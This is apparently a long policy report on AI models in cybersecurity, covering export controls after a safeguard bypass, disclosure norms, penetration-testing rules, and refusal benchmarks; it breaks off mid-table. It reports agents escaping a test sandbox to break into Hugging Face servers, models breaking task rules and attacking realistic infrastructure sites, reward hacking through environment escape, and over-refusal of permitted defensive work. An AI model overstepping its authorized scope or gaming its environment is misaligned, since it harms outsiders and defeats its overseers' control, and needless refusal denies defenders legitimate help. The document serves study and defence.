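Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had helped renegotiate Wassenaar's rules on intrusion software and win the exemptions for defenders. Anthropic showed her the research report behind the dispute and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked the model to fix code, which is ordinary defensive work and, in her view, not a bypass. Defenders need a model to repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test that confirms it works.

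She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose to consult her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so other specialists could not check her reading.

Moussouris judged safety by what the user asked for, and a request to repair a program is among the most harmless that a security model will receive. The government judged it by what the model produced, and a test that triggers a flaw can also be an exploit. Saebo and colleagues' experts would probably have agreed with neither, since they rated some minimal proofs of concept as almost ready for misuse and others as needing major new research.

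Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organized the letter because he feared the controls would set a precedent that would keep American models from doing defensive research. The signatories did not dispute that Mythos-class models can find flaws and write working exploits, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They argued that other models could do this too, so the controls took a tool from defenders while attackers still had alternatives.

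Following the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its first proposal has four criteria.

| Criterion | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
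| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain and breadth, based on Anthropic's evidence. The other two scores are less clear, because Moussouris describes a simple request followed by several manual steps. The two sides could at least have used the scale to argue about particular scores instead of whether a bypass was "narrow" or "serious". It does not set the score at which a government should withdraw a model from the market.

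### The cost of the fix

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

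Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic did block the technique, so the first prediction looks too pessimistic. The second held up because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the classifier cannot easily tell a programmer who wants a bug fixed from an attacker who wants to find it.

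The extra blocks may have added little safety. Blocked requests still go to the less restricted Claude Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so some users may get much the same answer anyway.

### No public threshold

While the controls were in force, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology.

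Commerce acted against Anthropic before the government's planned standard for models' hacking abilities was due. Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave agencies until August 1 to develop a way of measuring these abilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers of such models could then volunteer to show them to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

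The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

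Some secrecy may be justified, because attackers might learn from a published test which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the limit. But a small company that fine-tunes a model for exploit writing cannot tell whether the model is near an unpublished threshold. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could instead publish technical parameters in a temporary category of its control list, which would give every developer the same information.

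Commerce has not done that. Its next major rule on AI, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and restricts foreign access to advanced chips and the data centres that use them. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. The government had never enforced that regulation.

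## What vulnerability disclosure norms say about exploits

Security researchers follow published rules for handling dangerous flaws, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw often has to write an exploit to prove the flaw is real. The rules allow this but restrict who may see the exploit and when.

### From report to publication

The process usually has four steps:

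1. The finder privately tells the software's manufacturer or, for open-source software, its maintainers how to reproduce the flaw. The report often includes a proof of concept.
2. The recipient reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The recipient writes and tests a patch. Companies that build the software into their own products may get the patch early under an embargo, which means they promise to keep it secret until an agreed date.
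4. The recipient releases the patch with a public advisory. The finder may publish technical details then or later.

Two international standards describe how the recipient of a vulnerability report should handle it. ISO/IEC 29147 covers contact with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair between those two steps. Katie Moussouris co-wrote and co-edited both, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

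OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets rules for the company when it finds vulnerabilities. A security engineer reviews every finding before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI normally publishes only with the recipient's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are already using the flaw or the recipient does nothing.

### Deadlines for a fix

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline. Many other finders do, because manufacturers can leave a flaw unfixed if they don't have to fear publication. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gave manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw under its former *90+30 policy*. If they met the deadline, it waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it.

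In November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes a fixed number of days after its report, whether or not a patch exists. The table shows when details would become public for two flaws, one patched 47 days after the report and the other after 83 days.

| Policy | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
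| 90+30, until November 2026 | Day 77 | Day 113 |
| 90 days, current | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 60 days, from February 2, 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60, before the patch |
| 30 days, from January 3, 2028 | Day 30, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret afterwards only gives users a false sense of safety. Three days later, Anthropic announced its own change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic partly disagreed with Silvanovich, though, and will still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details.

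Both companies shortened their deadlines because models run by different people increasingly find the same flaws. They disagree about whether a written explanation still helps an attacker who already has the patch. They also treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines because attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one.

Manufacturers will have to work much faster to meet the new deadlines. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 reports from 2026 as closed by early November. Manufacturers closed 19 of them within 30 days, 36 within 60 and 54 within 90. Six other flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products. At that pace, a 30-day deadline would make two-thirds of the closed flaws public before they were fixed. Project Zero is shortening the deadline gradually because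 manufacturers warned that a sudden change could harm users.

### The argument over publishing proofs of concept

A public proof of concept lets administrators test their own systems and helps security companies write detection rules. It also lets outsiders check patches, which can fail. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the makers of PHP, the programming language used by most of the world's websites, had to repair an incomplete fix for a critical flaw they had patched in October.

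Some maintainers also think secrecy now achieves much less. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers can use their own models to find the flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

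The October PHP flaws show the harm that early publication can do. On August 11, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the flaws, which could let an outsider run code on a web server. While the maintainers were preparing the fix, Calif mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. The company deleted the video, but copies circulated. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP Foundation said this sped up other people's work on exploits.

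Then Chainguard, a company that had received the patch early, released it before the agreed time. Attackers could study the patch while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of exploits justified the decision, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports are not well supported.

The PHP Foundation found no working exploits among those circulating the evening before the patch, which suggests that not every attacker could already have found the flaws with a model, and that the video may have made a difference. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on October 17, four days before the patch, and that mass activity began shortly after it. The timing fits Silvanovich's view that attackers can learn a great deal from a patch alone, but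 it can't separate the effect of the patch from that of the video or the public advisory.

After the PHP response, OpenAI proposed sharing proofs of concept selectively. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan. Maintainers would decide who gets early access based on an organization's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the details secret. One organization might get only the signs of an attack to look for in its logs, while another that has to test a defence might get a working exploit.

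### GitHub's policy on exploits

In 2021, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had to decide which exploits its users could publish. Vumetric's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits* (2021) recounts that security researchers objected after GitHub removed a proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released patches about a week before the removal, while attackers were already breaking into unpatched servers.

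GitHub revised its proposed policy on exploits and malware after asking for comments. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits dual-use research, and GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well. The policy forbids using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime, data loss or physical damage. People may publish malware for others to study but may not use GitHub to deliver it to victims or to control infected machines.

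The policy has an exception for emergencies. If attackers widely abuse a research project by downloading its code from GitHub during an attack, GitHub may restrict access to that copy, usually by requiring people to log in. It makes such restrictions temporary where it can, and the project's owner can appeal. GitHub is stricter about npm, its service for installing JavaScript packages, because people use npm mainly to run code rather than study it, and a developer who installs a package might run an exploit without having read it.

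GitHub can assume good intent because it can watch how people use a file and restrict access later. A model cannot take back an exploit once a user has copied it. GitHub's policy also covers code that somebody has already written, so allowing it is a smaller step than writing a new exploit on request.

### Legal rules for researchers and manufacturers

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must try to avoid harming anyone. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

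The policy protects some research that the system's owner never approved, so a model that required authorization for every test would be stricter than federal prosecutors. But state prosecutors and private companies can still take a researcher to court, and a testing firm would be unwise to treat the policy as a substitute for a client's permission. The policy would also be hard for a model to apply, because good faith depends partly on what the researcher does with the findings afterwards.

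Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The law counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so an authorized penetration test does not trigger these deadlines.

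These reports go to public authorities through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer does not have to publish an exploit. But in 2023, while the law was being negotiated, security experts warned that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals.

### Flaws that models find

AI developers now report many flaws themselves. In one case, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reports that the model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. One of them, CVE-2026-15903, let a malicious web page read and overwrite memory it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately, and Google fixed the flaw.

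OpenAI publicly described CVE-2026-15903 on August 10, three weeks after it appeared in the public catalogue of flaws. In the same announcement, OpenAI mentioned more than 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" but did not name the system because it was still working with others to fix them.

Finding flaws on this scale creates a lot of work for the people who must confirm and fix them. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087, of which maintainers had patched 629, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had roughly tripled to 4,458.

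Most of the reports are probably valid. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic calls human review the bottleneck. It sent 3,225 candidates to maintainers without this independent check, sometimes because maintainers asked for unreviewed findings.

The maintainers have to repeat much of this checking. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that PHP relies on a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the group reaches a verdict. Barron (2026) announces in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the PHP Foundation briefly took on another developer to work through issues that weren't security flaws but were still worth fixing.

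AI developers have tried to limit the burden on maintainers. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending one project many findings, and to include a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic has also left some serious flaws unpublished after its 90-day deadline, and in November it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

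A testing firm whose model produces proofs of concept quickly could cause the same problem. Even if each one is accurate and goes only to the right maintainer, hundreds at once could delay work on a more urgent flaw. The firm therefore needs to limit how many reports it sends, which it can't do by judging each request on its own.

### How time and recipient change the harm

The harm an exploit can do depends on when someone gets it and who that person is. For an exploit against a hospital's login gateway, the effects might look like this:

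| Recipient | Before a patch | Soon after the patch | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's manufacturer | Helps it understand and fix the flaw | Helps it test the patch | Helps it check that a new version has not brought the flaw back |
| Hospital that ordered the test | Shows that it needs a workaround | Shows whether it installed the patch properly | Reveals a neglected machine |
| General public, including criminals | Exposes every organization with the gateway | Exposes those that have not updated, but helps defenders test | Usually adds little to existing tools |

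Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021, to show that a safeguard bypass becomes less serious once other tools can do what the model did. In its examples, someone bypasses a hypothetical model's safeguards and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic would consider this bypass serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find Log4Shell. It would give the same bypass the lowest severity rating today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

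Anthropic's high-uplift test is based on the same reasoning, because it measures what the model adds rather than how much damage the flaw can still do. A server that nobody has updated since 2021 is still vulnerable to Log4Shell, and breaking into it without permission is still a crime.

Flaws can also stay dangerous for a long time. Greig reports that at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP too old to receive the October patches when PHP's makers released them. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch.

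### A model with a fixed training date

If a firm used these differences to let its model write exploits only for patched flaws, the model would need information about patches released after its training. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), the record of a Chrome flaw, became public on July 20, 2026, and lists the version with the fix. A model trained on material up to June would have no information about the flaw or the fix. GPT-5.6-Cyber found the flaw after its training ended, so even it would have no information about Google's fix unless someone supplied it or the model looked the flaw up.

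Looking up a flaw in the catalogue helps, but the answer may be incomplete. The catalogue contains no details of a flaw still under embargo, and maintainers sometimes release a fix without an advisory. "Patched" is also ambiguous. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, points out that the original developers may have a fix long before the companies that build their software into other products pass it on. Only 11 of the 57 closed reports on Project Zero's page include a date when the first known user's device was protected.

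The rule would also block the proofs of concept that researchers send to maintainers before a patch exists. But allowing an exploit as soon as the patch appears would make it available while many systems are still vulnerable, as they were when mass attacks on PHP began.

Patch status is more useful for deciding who may receive an exploit than for deciding whether the model may write it. The firm could keep exploits for unpatched flaws in restricted storage and release them only to the affected client and the people responsible for the fix. The storage system could check the public catalogue daily and alert a manager when a patch appears, so the firm would not have to rely on the patch information the model had when it wrote the exploit.

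## When the model acts: targets, scope and damage

When a model only writes an exploit, a tester still decides where and when to run it. An agent, a model that runs tools itself, makes those decisions as it works. Suppose a hospital authorizes a test of its login gateway and a tester asks an agent to carry it out. The request is acceptable, but the agent could still attack a supplier's server behind the gateway, change a doctor's password when the hospital has allowed only scanning, or copy every patient record when one would have proved the flaw.

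### Rules of engagement

Human testers face the same dangers, so they agree on limits in writing. The NIST testing guide by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) includes a template for rules of engagement, a document that permits attacks that the client's policies would normally forbid and sets limits on them. The test team's leader and the client's senior management both sign it.

The document lists the addresses testers may attack and an "exclude list" of systems they must leave alone. NIST gives the example of a payroll database too important to risk. If another company hosts part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The document also states which actions the client allows, including whether testers may create or change files and what they must do with those files afterwards. To limit damage, it can restrict testing to quiet hours. It also states when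 testers must stop, for example if a test disrupts the network or a real attacker appears.

When the rules are unclear, testers ask a named contact at the client. They need specific permission, normally in writing, to depart from the rules. NIST also recommends recording every command, partly so that testers can answer accusations that they broke something.

A firm can give an agent the same document, but the agent may not follow it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated hacking tasks, each with a defined scope and set of rules. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of tests tried to break the rules in some runs, although AISI had not prompted them to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

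### Checking the target before deciding

Jones and colleagues, from the security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that models rely too much on the wording of a request. A model will probably refuse to help attack Wikipedia's web address, but this is a false refusal if the user is running a practice site under that address on their own machine. To avoid this mistake, Jones and colleagues propose a framework in which an agent inspects the target before deciding whether to help. The agent uses evidence such as the site's security certificate and the content of its pages to work out what kind of system it has found. It also considers the user's stated purpose.

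The decision depends on which of three categories the target belongs to.

| Category | Targets | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Government, healthcare, power grids, transportation | Always refuse |
| Green | Practice sites and dummy systems on the user's own machine | Always allow |
| Yellow | Everything else | Decide from the context |

Jones and colleagues chose the targets in the red category because attacks on them could cause immediate physical harm or disrupt society on a large scale. They call the list a starting point. Most security work falls into the yellow category, for which they give no detailed rules.

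Inspecting a target does not reveal whether its owner has agreed to a test. The framework avoids this problem for red and green targets by making permission irrelevant, but not for yellow targets, which include most companies that hire testers.

### How eight models behaved

To test whether models check their targets, Jones and colleagues built 20 challenges in which an agent looks for a flaw in a web page. All the targets belonged to the red category, and 12 concerned the power grid. The researchers ran each challenge in both an easy and a realistic setting.

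In the easy setting, the agent visited the real web address of an organization, such as a power company, and found a page with little on it except the flaw. The page was obviously a dummy, so the agent should have helped. In the realistic setting, the address showed the organization's actual website with the researchers' flawed page blended into it. The agent had every reason to think it was attacking a real organization and should have refused. Eight models attempted each challenge five times, for 800 runs per setting.

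| Model | Refusals, dummy page at a real address | Refusals, realistic site |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Three of the eight models refused every request in the easy setting, which used dummy pages. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that the address belonged to a real website, although the page was plainly a dummy. In the realistic setting, six models almost never refused. Seven refused less often there than in the easy setting, which is the reverse of what the framework requires. The two settings also used different instructions, so the realism of the sites may not explain the whole drop in refusals.

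Most of the models could tell that the realistic sites were live. Jones and colleagues showed each model the first page it had fetched and asked whether it came from a live site or a test environment. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the realistic sites as live 85% of the time but never refused to attack them. When the researchers asked it to explain its decisions after it had done the work, it sometimes apologized and requested proof of authorization.

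GPT-5.2 refused in 62% of its runs, but it had inspected the site before only 13 of its 62 refusals, so the rate makes it look more careful than it was. Jones and colleagues count 18 runs out of 800 in which a model inspected the target and then refused, as the framework requires. They attribute 13 of these to GPT-5.2 and three to GPT-5.1 Codex. The other two must have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Nova 2 Lite or Nemotron, since the remaining three models never refused.

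A low refusal rate on the dummy pages is not evidence of good judgement either. Jones and colleagues calculate a model's usefulness to security teams as *U* = *P* × (1 − *R*), where *P* is the share of flaws it finds on dummy pages and *R* is its refusal rate when those pages have real addresses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%, and Gemini 3 Flash came second with 24%. They attribute this to a general tendency to accept hacking tasks rather than to any awareness of the target.

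In nine further challenges, the agents explored real, unmodified websites without attacking anything and wrote a plan for testing them. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of these requests and Nemotron 4%, while the other six models refused none. A plan does no damage by itself, but a person or a less cautious model could carry it out.

The benchmark covers only flaws in websites, and developers have since released much stronger models, which may check their targets more carefully.

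### Critical systems also need testers

If a model must always refuse to attack hospitals and power grids, the testers whom hospitals and grid operators hire cannot use it for that work. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, by contrast, exists for authorized tests of critical infrastructure, and government red teams can apply for the tier below it. Many of the systems they test would be red targets under the framework.

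The red category is also crude because it depends on the sector rather than the system. The benchmark includes an airport's parking reservations and a nuclear plant's job applications. Flaws there could expose personal details but are unlikely to ground planes or cause a blackout. The systems that transfer money between banks are yellow, although Anthropic cites them alongside power grids as a reason for Specialized Access.

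The rule still makes sense for a public model that has no information about its users, because a mistake at a hospital could injure patients. A testing firm could keep the rule as a default, so that its agent refuses every red target unless the firm's job records list that exact system.

Anthropic also reaches defenders of hospitals and utilities through specialised tools, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These tools run the model in the background and give the user only a specific result, such as a suggested patch, so the user cannot ask the model for an exploit. A hospital can repair its software this way with little risk of misuse, but the tools don't help testers who need to find out whether an attack would work.

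### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can attack the wrong target even when nobody has made a harmful request. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with ExploitGym, a routine test at OpenAI. It has 898 tasks in which agents try to turn software flaws into working exploits inside an isolated environment. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that protect its public products, in order to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out of the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their tasks.

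Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the public version. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to comply with exploit requests, was not involved in the break-in.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained login credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found that they also used four accounts on other companies' services. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster within OpenAI. In late June, agents had broken into an internal OpenAI software service, and their heavy use made it unavailable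 on July 4. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Under rules of engagement, a client normally gets a list of the testers' addresses so it can recognize their attacks. Hugging Face had no such list and reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said OpenAI probably had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19.

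At least one agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. OpenAI believes that hopeless tasks were part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. In earlier training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for solutions they reached by breaking out of their assigned environment, which probably encouraged this behaviour.

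OpenAI responded by shutting down the research model, locking away its weights and delaying some training. It now runs high-risk agent work in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation. Automated monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and on-call staff can stop an experiment. OpenAI also added training examples about unauthorized access and harm to outsiders, and is extending its use of rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that assessment with hindsight.

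AISI had a similar incident when it ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. AISI reports that agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and knows of no real-world harm.

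### Precautions in training and around the model

OpenAI advises customers who use its security models to isolate them from sensitive systems and the open internet, specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and review risky actions before they happen. Most of these safeguards are outside the model, in the software and networks that control what it can do.

The firm can fully isolate an agent that writes exploits, because the agent can attack a copy of the hospital's gateway on the firm's own machine. A live penetration test targets the hospital's real gateway, so the firm could instead block all network traffic except to the addresses in the job record. This would stop the agent from attacking a mistyped address, however good its reasons seemed. But once the agent has broken into the gateway, it may be able to reach other machines from there, and the firm's network controls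 would not cover those connections. The agent would therefore also need training to check each new machine against the scope.

The firm could decide which actions to review using NIST's ratings of the risk each kind of technique poses to the target. NIST rates reading documents as minimal risk, identifying and scanning systems as moderate, and confirming a flaw by attacking it as high. An agent could read freely and scan within agreed limits, but wait for approval before running an exploit. The reviewer can be a person or another model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

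| Precaution | What training can teach | What belongs around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Check each new system and ask if its status is unclear | Address and exclusion lists from the job record, enforced by network controls |
| Risky actions | Choose the least damaging way to prove a flaw | Approval before exploits run |
| Damage | Stop when a system becomes unstable and remove leftover files | Limits on traffic and working hours, and a way to halt the agent |
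| Failed attempts | Report failure instead of looking for a way around the rules | Limits on time and computing power |
| Records | Report honestly what it did | A complete log that the agent cannot change |

Limits that depend on a particular contract should be enforced outside the model, because the firm can't retrain it for every job. Limits enforced this way also keep working if fine-tuning has weakened the model's earlier safety training. Training should cover habits that apply to every job, such as asking when the scope is unclear, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will find.

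Controls around the model can greatly reduce attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions of its coding product could cut these attacks to less than 1% of the earlier rate, without any change to the model.

A firm that trains an agent on its past penetration tests would have to choose the records carefully. If it keeps only the successful break-ins, the agent may learn that success is all that matters. The firm could leave out any test in which someone exceeded the scope, even if the attack worked, and include tests in which a tester found an unlisted server, stopped and called the client.

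## Measuring false refusals and false compliance

Whether a firm's model only answers questions or acts as an agent, the firm has to check that it refuses the right requests. The model can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

- **False refusal rate:** legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests
- **False compliance rate:** malicious requests fulfilled ÷ all malicious requests

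Neither the false refusal rate nor the false compliance rate means much on its own, because a model can reach 0% false refusals by refusing nothing and 0% false compliance by refusing everything.

### Ten thousand requests

Suppose 10,000 people each send one request to a model, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter blocks 5% of the legitimate requests and misses 20% of the malicious ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
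|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Attackers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Although the false refusal rate is only 5%, 86% of the people the filter blocks are defenders (495 of 575), because defenders outnumber attackers 99 to 1. At a testing firm, where almost every request is legitimate, nearly every block would be a mistake. If half of the 10,000 people were attackers, the same filter would block 250 defenders and 4,000 attackers, so only 6% of the blocked people would be defenders. Many benchmarks contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which makes a filter's blocks look much more accurate than they would be in everyday use.

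Overall accuracy is a poor summary too. The filter is right 94.85% of the time, but one that blocked nobody would be right 99% of the time.

A better single number is Youden's J, the share of malicious requests refused minus the share of legitimate requests refused. For this filter, J = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. But a stricter filter that blocked every attacker and 25% of defenders would also score 0.75. It would stop 20 more attackers and obstruct 1,980 more defenders, or 99 for each extra attacker. That might be a good trade for a public model that can write exploits for power stations, but a bad one for a testing firm. J isn't enough to choose between the filters because it doesn't account for how many attackers there are or how much harm each kind of error does.

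*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on biology research prompts. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of identical prompts, according to the abstract. Nine of them refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, so a test made only of those prompts would have rated these nine about equally safe. But they refused between 3% and 91% of benign prompts, according to the results page.

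### Meta's false refusal rate and what followed

Meta introduced a similar comparison for cybersecurity in 2024. Its first CyberSecEval test suite, released in December 2023, had measured how often models complied with requests for help with attacks. Average compliance was 52%, and 28% for a newer group of models the next spring. A model can lower its compliance rate by refusing anything that sounds like hacking, so the drop doesn't necessarily show progress.

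In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) added harmless prompts that a model might mistake for malicious ones, and measured how often models refused them. Several models had a false refusal rate below 15%. CodeLlama 70B refused 70% of the harmless prompts, although its refusal rate on attack requests was close to that of the leading models.

These models are now very old, and no single test has replaced *CyberSecEval 2*. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reports how often Llama 3 models complied with clearly malicious requests, along with other risks. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests how well models analyse malware and reason about threats. These skills are useful to defenders, but the benchmark does not test refusals. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 sets of malicious-code prompts but excludes the false refusal rate.

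Some developers now publish both rates for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test with 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as requests to test a website for flaws or analyse the output of a penetration test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times in its coding tool.

| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Permitted requests not fulfilled |
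|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |

Opus 5 was the most helpful of the four with permitted work and the worst at refusing malicious work. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests it should have helped with.

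Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it may add when it releases a model. Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with added classifiers meant to block penetration testing, so Fable 5.1 users would get much less help than Mythos 5.1 gave in the test. In separate tests, these classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples but blocked more defensive coding than the classifiers for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A firm comparing hosted models therefore needs the false refusal and false compliance rates for the whole system, while a firm that downloads a model needs them for the model alone.

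### Real requests from a defence competition

Developers usually write or select their own test prompts, which may differ from what defenders ask under pressure. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They sent the requests to three models from 2024 and counted every refusal as false because the competition was authorised.

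| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
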